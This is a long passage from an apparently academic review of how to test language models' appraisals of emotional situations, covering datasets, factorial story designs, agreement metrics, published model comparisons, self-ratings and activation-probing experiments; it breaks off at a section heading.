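*Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a short list of dimensions can miss. The researchers recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. Six raters then judged 1,496 short clips on 23 emotion words and five dimensions. The more annoyed or desperate a participant looked, the less pleasant the raters thought the situation was for them. Only desperation was also correlated with low goal conduciveness, perhaps because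 someone can be annoyed while still getting the exercise right. A study that measured only pleasantness would miss this difference. The evidence is modest because it comes from observers. Fournier and colleagues also counted a correlation only if at least two raters showed it, so they may have missed a weaker link between annoyance and goals.

Long lists also have drawbacks, because they are slow to rate and some of the appraisals may be uninformative. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, applied Yeo and Ong's 24 appraisals to 241 Reddit posts about COVID-19 and called the result CovidET-Appraisals. A trained rater needed about half an hour per post, partly because each rating required a written reason. About 80% of the answers for fairness, social norms and personal values were "not mentioned", so Zhan and colleagues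 dropped all three from their analysis. Ratings of how much circumstances were responsible hardly varied, because every post was about the pandemic, so they could do little to explain why one post was sad and another angry.

The best starting point is the emotions being compared. Comparing guilt with anger calls for responsibility, and comparing annoyance with desperation calls for goal conduciveness. Pleasantness should always be included because it is the most obvious alternative explanation. A pilot study then shows which appraisals vary and which ones readers can judge. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), trained readers added appraisals to 1,001 existing event descriptions. Troiano and colleagues report the readers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.63 for the writer's own responsibility,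 but only 0.31 for certainty. The readers still did well on average, and according to *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis* (2023), their ratings reproduced the links between appraisals and emotions from the original psychological studies.

### Where the stories come from and who rates them

For crowd-enVENT, 2,379 people completed sentences such as "I felt anger when/because…" with an event from their own lives and rated how they had appraised it. The main advantage of recalled events is that the person who lived through them knows how they felt. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) recommends taking appraisals directly from that person where possible. But people tend to recall typical cases. After three rounds, many of the events collected for sadness were deaths and illnesses, and many of those for joy were births and exam passes, so Troiano and colleagues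 gave later participants a list of forbidden topics for each emotion. Invented stories let the researcher change one detail and keep the rest, which a test of cause and effect requires, but only observers can rate them because nobody lived through the events.

Observers often disagree with the person who lived through an event. Five readers rated each of 1,200 crowd-enVENT texts. Averaged over all texts for an emotion, their appraisals were always within one point of the writers'. But for a single text, a reader picked the writer's emotion out of 13 options only 50% of the time, and two readers agreed with each other 52% of the time. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) also covers both perspectives, with 1,000 first-person accounts, 500 of which had five observers each. A language model reading a story is also an observer, so it is fair to compare it with other observers. Comparing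 them all with the writer's own ratings shows what they missed. A named character is safer than "I" in the story, because a chatbot could take "I" to mean the user or itself, and the researcher would not know whose emotion it was rating.

Whether to name the emotion depends on the purpose. Readers who know the emotion agree more about the appraisals, which is useful for labelling an existing collection, but they may infer the appraisals from the emotion word rather than from the event. In *Appraisal Trajectories in Narratives Reveal Distinct Patterns of Emotion Evocation*, Schäfer, Wagner and Klinger (2026) had the model Llama 3.3 rate 13,000 five-sentence stories with and without the emotion named. Naming it changed most average ratings by less than a point on the five-point scale, but the rating for a clash with the character's standards rose by 1.0 for anger, 1.1 for guilt and 1.4 for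 shame. The model had probably inferred the clash from the word "shame". A study of how a model gets from event to emotion should therefore leave the word out, as Troiano and colleagues did when they replaced emotion words with dots for their readers.

The number of raters matters because individual ratings are noisy. Two readers of the same crowd-enVENT text differed by a root mean square of 1.48 points on the appraisal scales. If their errors are independent and equally large, one reader's error has a standard deviation of $1.48/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.05$, and the average of $n$ readers has an error of

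$\dfrac{1.05}{\sqrt{n}}$

That is 0.47 points for five readers and 0.33 for ten. Zhan and colleagues had a second rater for only 40 of their 241 posts, enough to measure agreement but not to reduce the noise much. With several raters, researchers can also study disagreement, which constructionists expect and which is lost when ratings are averaged.

Longer scenarios give more context but are harder to control. The accounts in crowd-enVENT average about 20 words, so changing one detail is easy, but readers have to guess a good deal about the situation. Those in CAREBench average 95 words and often involve several emotions. People who reported any positive emotion chose an average of about four positive emotion words, so a researcher who scored a model against only one of them would mark other correct answers wrong. GPT-4o drafted the CAREBench accounts from participants' answers and the participants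 then corrected the drafts, so the accounts are not entirely in people's own words.

Most studies collect ratings once, at the end of the text. Schäfer and colleagues instead showed the model the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, collecting ratings at each step. Ratings of the character's own responsibility fell in stories about anger and rose in stories about trust, but ended at about the same level, so a single rating at the end would have missed the difference. A language model also wrote the stories, so the pattern may reflect how models tell stories more than how people experience events. Collecting ratings as a story unfolds is worth the extra work for testing Scherer's sequence, or for cases like Skerry and Saxe's dieter, where the order of events matters.

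### Changing one appraisal at a time

In a *minimal contrast*, two texts differ in only one appraisal. Even a small change in wording can alter more than one. Troiano and colleagues compare "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". The words are nearly the same, but the dog's death is unpleasant and goes against the writer's wishes, while the tyrant's may be pleasant and wanted. If the emotion changes from relief to sadness, we can't tell which appraisal was responsible.

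In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) built a related contrast into a benchmark of 1,000 sentences, each describing one event that pleases one person and upsets another. In one sentence, Maya receives an early acceptance email, and Jordan, who thought they were applying as a pair, discovers that she applied without him. Since the event is the same for both, a model has to work out what it means to each. But Maya and Jordan differ in goals, responsibility and expectations at once, so the sentence cannot isolate a single appraisal. Every item also has exactly one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion, which makes the task easier for a model that knows this.

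GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes from Reddit posts about personal conflicts. A program rejected any scene that contained one of about 70 words and phrases for feelings and facial expressions, and also checked things like length. GPT-5.2 wrote two versions of each scene, one with a physical trigger, such as a spilled drink, and one with a trigger that someone sees or hears. The two versions come closer to a contrast between two texts, but they differ in how the event happens, not in a chosen appraisal, and the published set contains only one version of each scene.

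Two people labelled the scenes independently and agreed on 84% of the pleasant emotions and 89% of the unpleasant ones. GPT-5.5, the best of seven language models, reached an average F1 score of 67.3 out of 100. F1 combines the share of an emotion's cases that a model finds with how often the model is right when it names that emotion. GPT-5.5 found 96% of the cases of relief but only 20% of the cases of joy, most often because it labelled joyful characters as relieved. Because relief requires an earlier threat, asking the model whether there had been one would show whether it had misread the scene or only chosen a different word.

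### Eight versions of one story

For contrasts in a single appraisal, researchers will usually have to write their own stories. A *factorial design* is a systematic way to do so, because it combines every level of each appraisal with every level of the others. This story varies pleasantness, responsibility and control:

> Priya and Tom are selling bread at a town fair. At noon, Tom decides to move their stall next to the fountain. By two o'clock they have sold almost none of the bread. The fair's rules do not allow Priya to move the stall again before closing time.

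The researcher asks what Priya feels. Changing "almost none" to "almost all" makes the outcome pleasant. Priya is responsible if she decides on the move instead of Tom, and she has control if the rules "allow" another move. These three dimensions, with two levels each, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the scenario.

| Bread sold | Who moved the stall | Priya can move it again | Priya cannot move it again |
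|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Priya | Guilt, some hope | Guilt, more sadness |
| Almost none | Tom | Anger, some hope | Anger, more sadness |
| Almost all | Priya | Pride | Pride |
| Almost all | Tom | Gratitude | Gratitude |

As in the failed-code example, the predictions about sadness are the least certain. The design can also show whether one appraisal changes the effect of another. Let $A$ be the average anger rating. Then the interaction between responsibility and outcome is

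$(A_{\text{Tom, none}} - A_{\text{Priya, none}}) - (A_{\text{Tom, all}} - A_{\text{Priya, all}})$

Suppose anger after poor sales averages 6 when Tom is responsible and 2 when he isn't, and anger after good sales averages 1 in both cases. Tom's responsibility then raises anger by 4 after poor sales and by 0 after good sales, a difference of 4. Appraisal theory predicts a positive difference, because Tom's responsibility should cause anger only when things go badly. A model that associated other people's decisions with anger regardless of the outcome would score near zero.

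One story proves little, since the answers might depend on details such as the bread or the fair. With 24 stories there are 24 × 8 = 192 texts, and with ten readers each there are 1,920 readings. If each reader rates four appraisals (pleasantness, Priya's responsibility, Tom's responsibility and Priya's control) and six emotions (guilt, anger, sadness, hope, pride and gratitude), that makes 19,200 ratings. Eighty people can provide them if each reads one version of every story, with three stories for each of the eight combinations. Readers who saw two versions of a story might guess the purpose of the study. For the same reason, the model should get each text in a new conversation. Ratings of the same story are not independent, so the strength of the evidence is limited more by the number of stories than by the number of ratings.

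The appraisal ratings show whether the changes worked as planned. Allowing another move should raise Priya's control and leave the other three appraisals alone. It will probably also make the bad outcome a little less unpleasant, and the researcher should rewrite the sentence if that effect is large. Pleasantness and goal conduciveness also change together in this story, because good sales are pleasant due to being Priya's goal. The researcher could tell annoyance from desperation by adding a noisy generator beside the stall, which is unpleasant however much bread they sell, but this would double the number of versions to 16.

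### Signs that the scenarios are faulty

If a program that only counts words can identify the emotion in a story, the wording reveals it. Lists of banned words catch only some of these cases. In the acceptance-email sentence from *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Jordan "confronts" Maya, and in another sentence an angry character "argues" with the staff. Neither word names an emotion, but both describe what angry people do. It is safer to end the story before the character reacts. The topic can also reveal the emotion. "Spider" is among the most common nouns in crowd-enVENT's accounts of fear, and "degree" and "award" are among those in its accounts of pride. This matters less in a factorial design, because all eight versions have the same topic.

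The test items may also be in the model's training data. Troiano et al. and Zhan et al. published their data online, and the Reddit posts were public before that. Two signs of this are that the model can complete an item word for word from its first half, and that it does clearly better on published items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new stories and keeping them offline until the test.

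Model-written scenarios can be too typical. Readers then agree almost perfectly, ratings cluster at the ends of the scales, and names and plots recur. Bommana and colleagues required a typical trigger for each emotion, such as an identifiable helper for gratitude, so a model could do well by recognising the triggers. A character called Maya appears in two of the three example scenes they print, though three scenes are a tiny sample. A list of forbidden topics can help, as it did with human writers. The set should always include some stories written by people, to show whether authorship affects the results.

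The last fault is two appraisals that always change together. In crowd-enVENT's accounts of guilt, for instance, people tended to see themselves as both responsible for the event and in control of it. If two appraisals have a correlation of $r$ across the stories, the variance of each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

$\dfrac{1}{1 - r^2}$

At $r = 0.9$ the factor is about 5.3, so the study needs roughly five times as many stories for the same precision. At $r = 1$ no number of stories is enough. In the bread story the planned levels of responsibility and control are uncorrelated, but readers may assume that whoever moved the stall once can move it again, so the researcher should calculate the correlation from the readers' ratings as well as from the plan.

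## Asking models for appraisals and comparing them with people

Once the stories are ready, a researcher can ask a language model and a group of people to rate them. This works with any chatbot, even one whose activations outsiders can't access. But a model's ratings can match people's on one measure and differ in an important way on another, so the researcher has to choose the measure as carefully as the prompt.

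### From a story to a set of ratings

A query contains a story, a question and a scale. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) gave GPT-4 the 200 stories from Skerry and Saxe's brain-scanning experiment and the questions people had answered about them. One question asks whether the situation was a pleasant experience for the character, from 0 for very unpleasant to 10 for very pleasant. For the bread stall, a researcher could ask how much influence Priya has over the afternoon's sales, from 1 for none to 9 for complete control. People should get exactly the same wording as the model, since a difference in the question can look like a difference in appraisal.

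Each appraisal should have its own query, because a model's answer to one question can influence its answer to the next. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 rate 1,200 crowd-enVENT texts on all 21 appraisals at once, then tried asking it to name the writer's emotion first. Naming the emotion raised the error in its ratings of the writer's own responsibility from 1.03 to 2.26 points on a five-point scale, although it reduced the error for some other appraisals.

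The researcher also needs several answers to each query, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the answers are nearly the same every time. Ruder and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and ran 108 of the texts five times. The ratings from different runs correlated at 0.87 on average, ranging from 0.67 for attention to 0.97 for pleasantness.

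Repeated answers from one model are no substitute for answers from a group of people. A single GPT-4 rating was slightly closer to the writer's own rating than a single reader's was, with an error of 1.45 points against 1.57. But when Ruder and colleagues took the majority answer out of five, the readers had the lower error, 0.99 against 1.12. This is probably because five people make different mistakes, while five answers from GPT-4 mostly repeat the same ones.

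How many people to ask depends on what the researcher wants to compare. The latest version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gave 270 everyday scenarios to 72 people and eight language models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with one query per appraisal for the models. Each scenario had about 3.7 human ratings per appraisal. The reliability of their averages was 0.441, so less than half of the variation came from real differences between scenarios, and the rest came from differences between raters. Even a model that knew the true average for every scenario could then reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.441} \approx 0.66$ with the measured averages. If one rating has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

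$\rho_k = \dfrac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$

Here $\rho_1$ is about 0.18, so ten people per scenario would give a reliability of 0.68 and twenty would give 0.81. The average profile of a whole emotion is much more reliable because it pools many scenarios. When the researchers split their participants into two random halves, the two sets of profiles correlated at 0.91.

### Correlation, error, agreement and sensitivity

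Suppose $m_i$ is the model's rating of item $i$, $p_i$ is the average human rating, and $\bar m$ and $\bar p$ are the means over all $n$ items. The correlation is

$r = \dfrac{\sum (m_i - \bar m)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i - \bar m)^2 \sum (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$

It is 1 when the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's, even if they are all two points too high. The root mean square error, or RMSE, does count such a shift:

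$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\sum (m_i - p_i)^2}$

But a model's error can be small just because people's average ratings hardly vary. *Emotionally Aligned?* (Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, March 2026) compared language models with 106 people on 11 short stories. Seven stories were about emotions such as joy, fear and shame, and four were about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. The models rated the strength of each emotion from 0 to 1, ten times per story. On the first seven stories, DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.08, and its ratings explained 68% of the variation in people's ratings. On the other four, its error was only 0.03, but its ratings explained just 20% of the variation. People's average ratings of those four stories were probably so similar that almost any moderate guess would have been close.

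GPT-4o did much better on the same four stories, explaining 61% of the variation. But when it had to choose a single emotion for each story, its choices explained none of the variation in how often people chose each emotion. These results show that a low error can be misleading, though four stories are too few to rank models.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters and corrects it for chance:

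$\alpha = 1 - \dfrac{D_o}{D_e}$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the texts. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Alpha also works for any number of raters, so a researcher can calculate it for people alone to see how much agreement the stories allow.

None of these measures shows directly whether a model responds to a change in the story. For that, the researcher needs two versions that differ in one appraisal, and can divide the change in the model's rating by the change in people's:

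$S = \dfrac{m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}$

An $S$ of 1 means the model responds to the change as strongly as people do, and an $S$ of 0 means it does not respond. The calculation makes sense only if people responded clearly.

### An invented example: the model that ignores control

In two versions of the bread story, Tom moves the stall and sales are poor. The rules allow Priya to move it again in only one of them. The numbers in this table are invented and are on scales from 1 to 9.

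| Appraisal | People, can move | People, cannot move | Model, can move | Model, cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Priya's responsibility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's responsibility | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Effort | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Priya's control | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When the rules changed, people's ratings of control fell by 4 points and the model's did not change, so $S = 0/4 = 0$. Averaging over the two versions hides this difference. People's average profile is 2, 2, 8, 7, 6, 5 and the model's is 1, 2, 9, 8, 6, 4, with a correlation of 0.98 and an error of only 0.82 points. If the model's emotion ratings depend on its appraisals, they will also fail to distinguish the version in which Priya can still hope to save the afternoon from the one in which she can't.

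Averaging over the versions hides some of the problem, but even within the two versions the correlations are 0.89 and 0.98. This is because most of the variation in a profile comes from large differences that any reader would get right, such as Tom's responsibility being high and pleasantness being low. It is better to calculate the correlation for each appraisal separately, across many stories. This model's correlation for control would then be near zero, or undefined if it gave every story a 4.

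### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

Problems with appraisals of control already appeared in the first studies of real models. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) used a clinical questionnaire on stress and coping with 18 stories, each told in three stages. Half are about conflicts, such as colleagues complaining that you avoid difficult work, and half are about losses, such as a close friend moving away. The 100 adults in the original human study judged that they had more control over the conflicts than over the losses, and less control over both as the trouble went on.

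Ratings from three OpenAI models followed much of this pattern over time. All three gave more cheerful ratings after a good ending than after a bad one, and GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003 rated control lower at the second stage than at the first. But GPT-4 rated control about the same for conflicts and losses. Text-davinci-003 rated them differently, though it put the chance of the situation improving by itself at zero throughout. All three models rated control lower than people did.

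The prompt also affected the results. When GPT-4 answered several questions at once, its ratings of control in the conflicts rose over time instead of falling. None of the eight prompt variants produced the human pattern for both control and the chance of improvement. Yongsatianchot and colleagues suggest that people know from experience what they can do about a quarrel with coworkers, which the short stories don't spell out. Conflicts and losses also differ in many ways besides control, so even a model that rated them differently might have been responding to one of those other differences.

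Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, avoided both problems by stating the appraisals in the story and varying them systematically. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges. The versions differ in which college she wants, which one accepts her, and whether she thinks she can influence the decision. The researchers then left out one piece of information and asked for it. For example, they described Amy's wishes, her rejection and her feeling frustrated rather than disappointed, and asked whether she thought she had any influence. They made 1,280 questions from 20 background stories, half of them with a picture of a facial expression, and collected about 20 answers to each from 567 people.

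GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each received a score for how often they chose the same answer as the majority of human participants. On the text-only questions about goals and control, Claude matched the majority's choice of emotion 62% of the time. The average person matched the other participants' majority 64% of the time, and chance was 25%. Claude scored 87% on whether the character felt in control, compared with 73% for people, and 61% on whether the character felt safe, compared with 70% for people. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about 7 percentage points overall.

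Claude's 87% doesn't mean that it understood control better than people, because a program that always gave the most popular answer would score 100%, while people score lower whenever they disagree. Using the majority's answer was still a good decision, because people often didn't give the answers that appraisal theory supplied. In the stories about safety and expectedness, people chose the theory's emotion label only 41% of the time, but chose the other participants' majority answer 69% of the time.

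Tak and Gratch asked whether GPT-4 rates an event like the person who lived through it or like an onlooker. On Skerry and Saxe's stories, which people rated only as onlookers, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 for pleasantness and 0.89 for the character's own responsibility. They then tested GPT-4 on the crowd-enVENT texts that both writers and readers had rated. The table gives alpha for some of the 21 appraisals.

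| Appraisal | GPT-4 and writer | Average reader and writer | GPT-4 and average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Own responsibility | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Others' responsibility | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Own control | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Anticipated consequences | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed more with the average reader's than with the writer's on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Tak and Gratch conclude that it has learned the viewpoint of an average observer. That is plausible, but averaging five readers' ratings also removes much of their individual noise, while each writer's rating comes from one person. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if GPT-4's ratings reflected both viewpoints equally well. Comparing GPT-4 with one reader at a time would be fairer.

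The low figures for control are partly due to the texts, since readers also had trouble judging it. But the models also seem biased. *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) describes a study of 5,636 autobiographical accounts in English, French and German, in which GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 predicted emotions such as joy and anger well but were close to random on control and power. In a second study, both models' ratings of events resembled those of a cooperative, emotionally aware person with little power and little confidence in their own abilities, which fits the low control ratings of 2023. Together with Claude's good score on Amy's story, these results suggest that the models had learned how control affects emotions but were poor at judging how much control a person had.

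### Good emotion scores with weak appraisals

Models had similar trouble with responsibility in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, the study of stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one task, four models read 150 stories that stated a player's emotion but not how the game had ended, then rated, among other things, how responsible each player was. An angry player should generally hold the other player more responsible than a regretful player would. Llama 3.1's ratings did not differ significantly between the six emotions, either for the player's own responsibility ($F = 1.78$) or for the other player's ($F = 1.14$). $F$ compares the variation between emotions with the variation within each emotion, and is around 1 when the emotion makes no difference.

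With 25 stories per emotion, the test could have missed a small effect, and the Llama model was small, with 8 billion weights. The other three models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, did give different ratings for different emotions, but the ratings didn't reliably match what appraisal theory predicts. In the opposite task, from situation to emotion, the models' answers depended mostly on the outcome and fairness, and very little on responsibility. Google's Gemma gave high anger ratings whenever a story mentioned unfairness, even if the player had done well.

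CAREBench, from May 2026, tested newer models on longer and more natural accounts. Sun and colleagues asked six models to explain how the storyteller saw the event, rate it on 22 appraisals and predict the emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had slightly smaller appraisal errors than individual human observers (0.357 and 0.365 against 0.389, on a normalised scale). They also identified unpleasant emotions better than the observers, but missed more of the pleasant ones, often including hope and gratitude. The models had most difficulty rating responsibility, control and certainty, and did relatively well at rating whether the event mattered to the storyteller.

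The researchers then tested whether the models' ratings followed a change in the appraisal. For each appraisal, they selected accounts where the storyteller's rating was on one side of the scale's midpoint and an observer's was on the other. They gave the model the account with the storyteller's written explanation, then with the observer's instead, and checked whether the model's rating moved in the same direction as the human ratings. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 followed the change fairly well on most appraisals. Llama 3.1 followed it weakly, and EmoLlama, a model specially trained on emotion data, hardly followed it at all.

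Yet Llama scored 0.60 on unpleasant emotions (F1, from 0 to 1), close to Qwen's 0.62 and above the human observers' 0.56. On these scores alone, Llama and Qwen would seem to understand the accounts about equally well, so Sun and colleagues warn that emotion scores may overstate a model's understanding. Their test is also lenient, because an explanation such as "there was nothing I could do" states the appraisal outright, whereas in the bread story the model has to infer Priya's lack of control from the fair's rules. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) raises the same concern about models that also process images, and scores their appraisals separately from their choice of emotion.

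Reasoning helped models with the Amy stories but usually not in CAREBench. In CAREBench, the storyteller's own explanation reduced the appraisal errors of all six models, but explanations that the models wrote themselves mostly made their results worse. GPT-5.2's score for unpleasant emotions fell by 0.10. The models' explanations tended to exaggerate emotions, which probably affected the later ratings. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help when the model has to combine facts given in the story, as with Amy, and to hurt when it has to guess what was on someone's mind. In a study of conversations, *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (Wang, Teotia and colleagues, 2026), telling models what a speaker had expected improved their predictions of emotion by at most 2.4%, and telling them only that an expectation had been violated often made the predictions worse. The models also predicted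 too often that a speaker's emotion would stay the same.

The two studies differ again on whether models capture disagreement between people. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and found that the spread of answers was closer to people's than random guessing would be, though that is an easy standard to beat. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's repeated ratings vary most on the appraisals where human observers disagree most, and found correlations between −0.06 and 0.20 for four openly available models. Repeated samples are therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, models' ratings also clustered more tightly by emotion than people's did.

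### Knowing how people appraise, and appraising for oneself

Matching people perfectly on every one of these measures wouldn't show that a model appraises events itself, because a table of the average human ratings for each story would match them just as well. Unlike the table, a language model can also rate stories nobody has rated before. That is good evidence that it has learned how people appraise events, which is useful for replying to someone like Ben. But to appraise an event for itself, the model would need a goal of its own. Selling bread is Priya's goal, and the model can rate her afternoon as unpleasant without having that goal.

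One could reply that the researcher should instead ask the model to rate a situation as its own, which would make the rating a self-appraisal. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) argues that such a report counts as evidence of the state it describes only if the report is about the system that produces it and the state is among the causes of the report.

Writing "you" in the prompt is not enough to meet the first condition. *Too Categorical to be Human* uses prompts that begin with "Imagine that you recently" and then describe an everyday human situation. The prompts also name the emotion "you" felt, so a model can give sensible ratings from the emotion word alone. The stress questionnaire also addresses its reader as "you", but there the word referred to whoever the prompt described. When Yongsatianchot and colleagues told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to act as a person with depression, both models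 gave lower ratings for control and more self-blaming answers.

Šekrst found the same problem when asking for a diary. One small model, trained to act as an assistant, described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary, but wrote about life as an AI in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI. Šekrst also traced such statements back through the training data and found that the usual denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used afterwards. These models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so larger assistants might behave differently.

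A stricter version of the self-rating test asks a model to rate work it has actually done. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement, and then rate their own work from 1 to 10 on effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to goals and confidence. If the ratings reflect how well the model did, they should predict which answers were wrong.

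Models' ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than their ratings of confidence, the scale that researchers normally use. On the standard tasks, the best scale for each model improved on confidence by 8 to 10 percentage points on average, measured as the chance that a right answer gets a better rating than a wrong one (guessing would give 50%). Pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals predicted very little on their own. People normally find a task less pleasant when they struggle with it and fail, so these results are weak support at best for the idea that the models appraise their work as good or bad for themselves.

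These ratings meet the first condition better than the imagined scenarios do, because they concern the model's own answer. Whether they meet the second remains open, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings come from self-monitoring. A model could reread its answer, notice that the problem was long and hard, and report high effort, as any reader might. To test this, a researcher could ask for ratings of the same task and answer from a second model of similar ability, and from the first model when it is told that someone else wrote the answer. If these outside ratings predict the failures just as well, the self-ratings are no evidence of special access. If the self-ratings are better predictors, they must depend on something not in the text, which the researcher can look for in the activations and change.

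## Finding appraisal dimensions inside a model and changing them

A model may answer that Tom is to blame for the failed bread stall and that Priya is angry. It may have used the first judgement to reach the second, or it may have learned the two answers separately. Its ratings would be the same in both cases, so a researcher has to examine and change its activations to tell them apart. Tak and colleagues ran the main study that does this.

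### Reading emotions and appraisals from activations

Tak and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, from families such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They gave each model the 6,800 accounts in crowd-enVENT. The prompt began with two solved examples, "My first child was born" (joy) and "My dog died last week" (sadness). The model's answer was whichever of 13 labels (12 emotions and "neutral") had the highest probability as the next word. The researchers restricted the choice because when the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, could answer with any word, its answers rarely matched the writers' labels.

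The models chose the writer's label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% by chance. Later experiments used only the accounts on which model and writer agreed, which left at least 2,700 per model. This makes sense for studying how a model gets an emotion right, but it favours typical cases and discards the mistakes, which could have been a good test. If a model answers "anger" where the writer felt guilt, then according to appraisal theory it probably also misjudged who was responsible, and researchers could check this with a probe.

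Each layer of these models has two parts. An attention unit collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward unit then processes the result at the current position. Both add their output to the activation from the layer before:

$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$

Here $l$ is the layer number, $a$ is the attention unit's output and $m$ is the feed-forward unit's output. A signal that one layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it.

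The probes read the activation $x$ at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The emotion probe gives each emotion $e$ a score, $w_e \cdot x + b_e$, and picks the highest. Each appraisal $a$ has its own probe, $v_a \cdot x + b_a$, which predicts the writer's rating from 1 to 5.

The researchers trained a separate set of probes at every layer. In all ten models, the emotion probe improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it levelled off at layer 10.

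The appraisal probes were trained only on Llama 3.2 1B, with results reported for pleasantness, unpleasantness, self-agency (the writer's own responsibility), other-agency (someone else's responsibility), predictability and suddenness. Their performance levelled off at about layer 10, as it did for the emotion probes. This is consistent with appraisal theory, which requires information about responsibility to be present no later than the emotion, but it is weak support because the two appear at the same time. A small neural network used as a probe also found much more information about emotions in the early layers than the linear probe did, so a linear probe can miss a signal for several layers after it first appears.

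### Moving an emotion from one account to another

Tak and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the model uses the information the probes detect. In this method, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the collection includes the accounts "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", whose writer felt pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife", whose writer felt fear. Suppose the researcher copies an activation from the knife run into the cobbler run. If the model then answers "fear" about the cobbler, that activation carried what the model needed to give this answer.

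Copying the whole activation had no effect in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and usually worked from layer 10 onwards. Success in the late layers is unsurprising because the activation there holds nearly everything that determines the next word. Copying only the attention units' output is more informative, and it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying the feed-forward units' output showed a similar peak slightly later. When five neighbouring layers were copied at a time, the same pattern appeared in the middle layers of all ten models.

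Other tests on the small model supported this. Setting the attention output at layer 10 to zero clearly reduced accuracy, while removing attention after that layer had little effect. Layer 9 was also the first at which the last token drew mainly on the emotionally important words in the account. As a control, the researchers kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of each account instead of the emotion. The final layers then mattered most, so the format alone does not explain the result for the middle layers.

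The middle layers therefore seem to gather the information the model needs to name an emotion, but patching doesn't show what that information is. The activation from the knife account could already contain the answer "fear", or it could contain only the information that something dangerous and unpleasant happened, which later layers use to compute the answer.

### Comparing appraisal vectors with emotion vectors

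The weights of the two kinds of probe, $v_a$ and $w_e$, are directions in the same space, so the researchers could compare them by their cosine similarity:

$\cos(v_a, w_e) = \dfrac{v_a \cdot w_e}{\|v_a\|\,\|w_e\|}$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarities fitted appraisal theory at every layer. For example, the vectors for joy and pride pointed towards pleasantness, and the vector for anger pointed towards other-agency. But the similarities were strongest in the early layers and faded to almost nothing by the last one.

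This is puzzling because the probes work worst in the early layers. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model first bases emotions on appraisals, and that the two separate once the emotion is determined. A simpler possibility is that both probes rely on the same few words in the early layers. A word like "died" is evidence for both sadness and low pleasantness, so the two vectors would point in related directions even if the model had not evaluated anything yet.

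The fading is also weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Suppose activations consist of two numbers that are correlated at 0.9 across the accounts. An appraisal probe that reads only the first number has the vector (1, 0), and an emotion probe that reads only the second has the vector (0, 1). The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, but the probes' readings correlate at 0.9. The researchers would need to report the correlation between the readings as well as the angle between the vectors.

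### Isolating one appraisal

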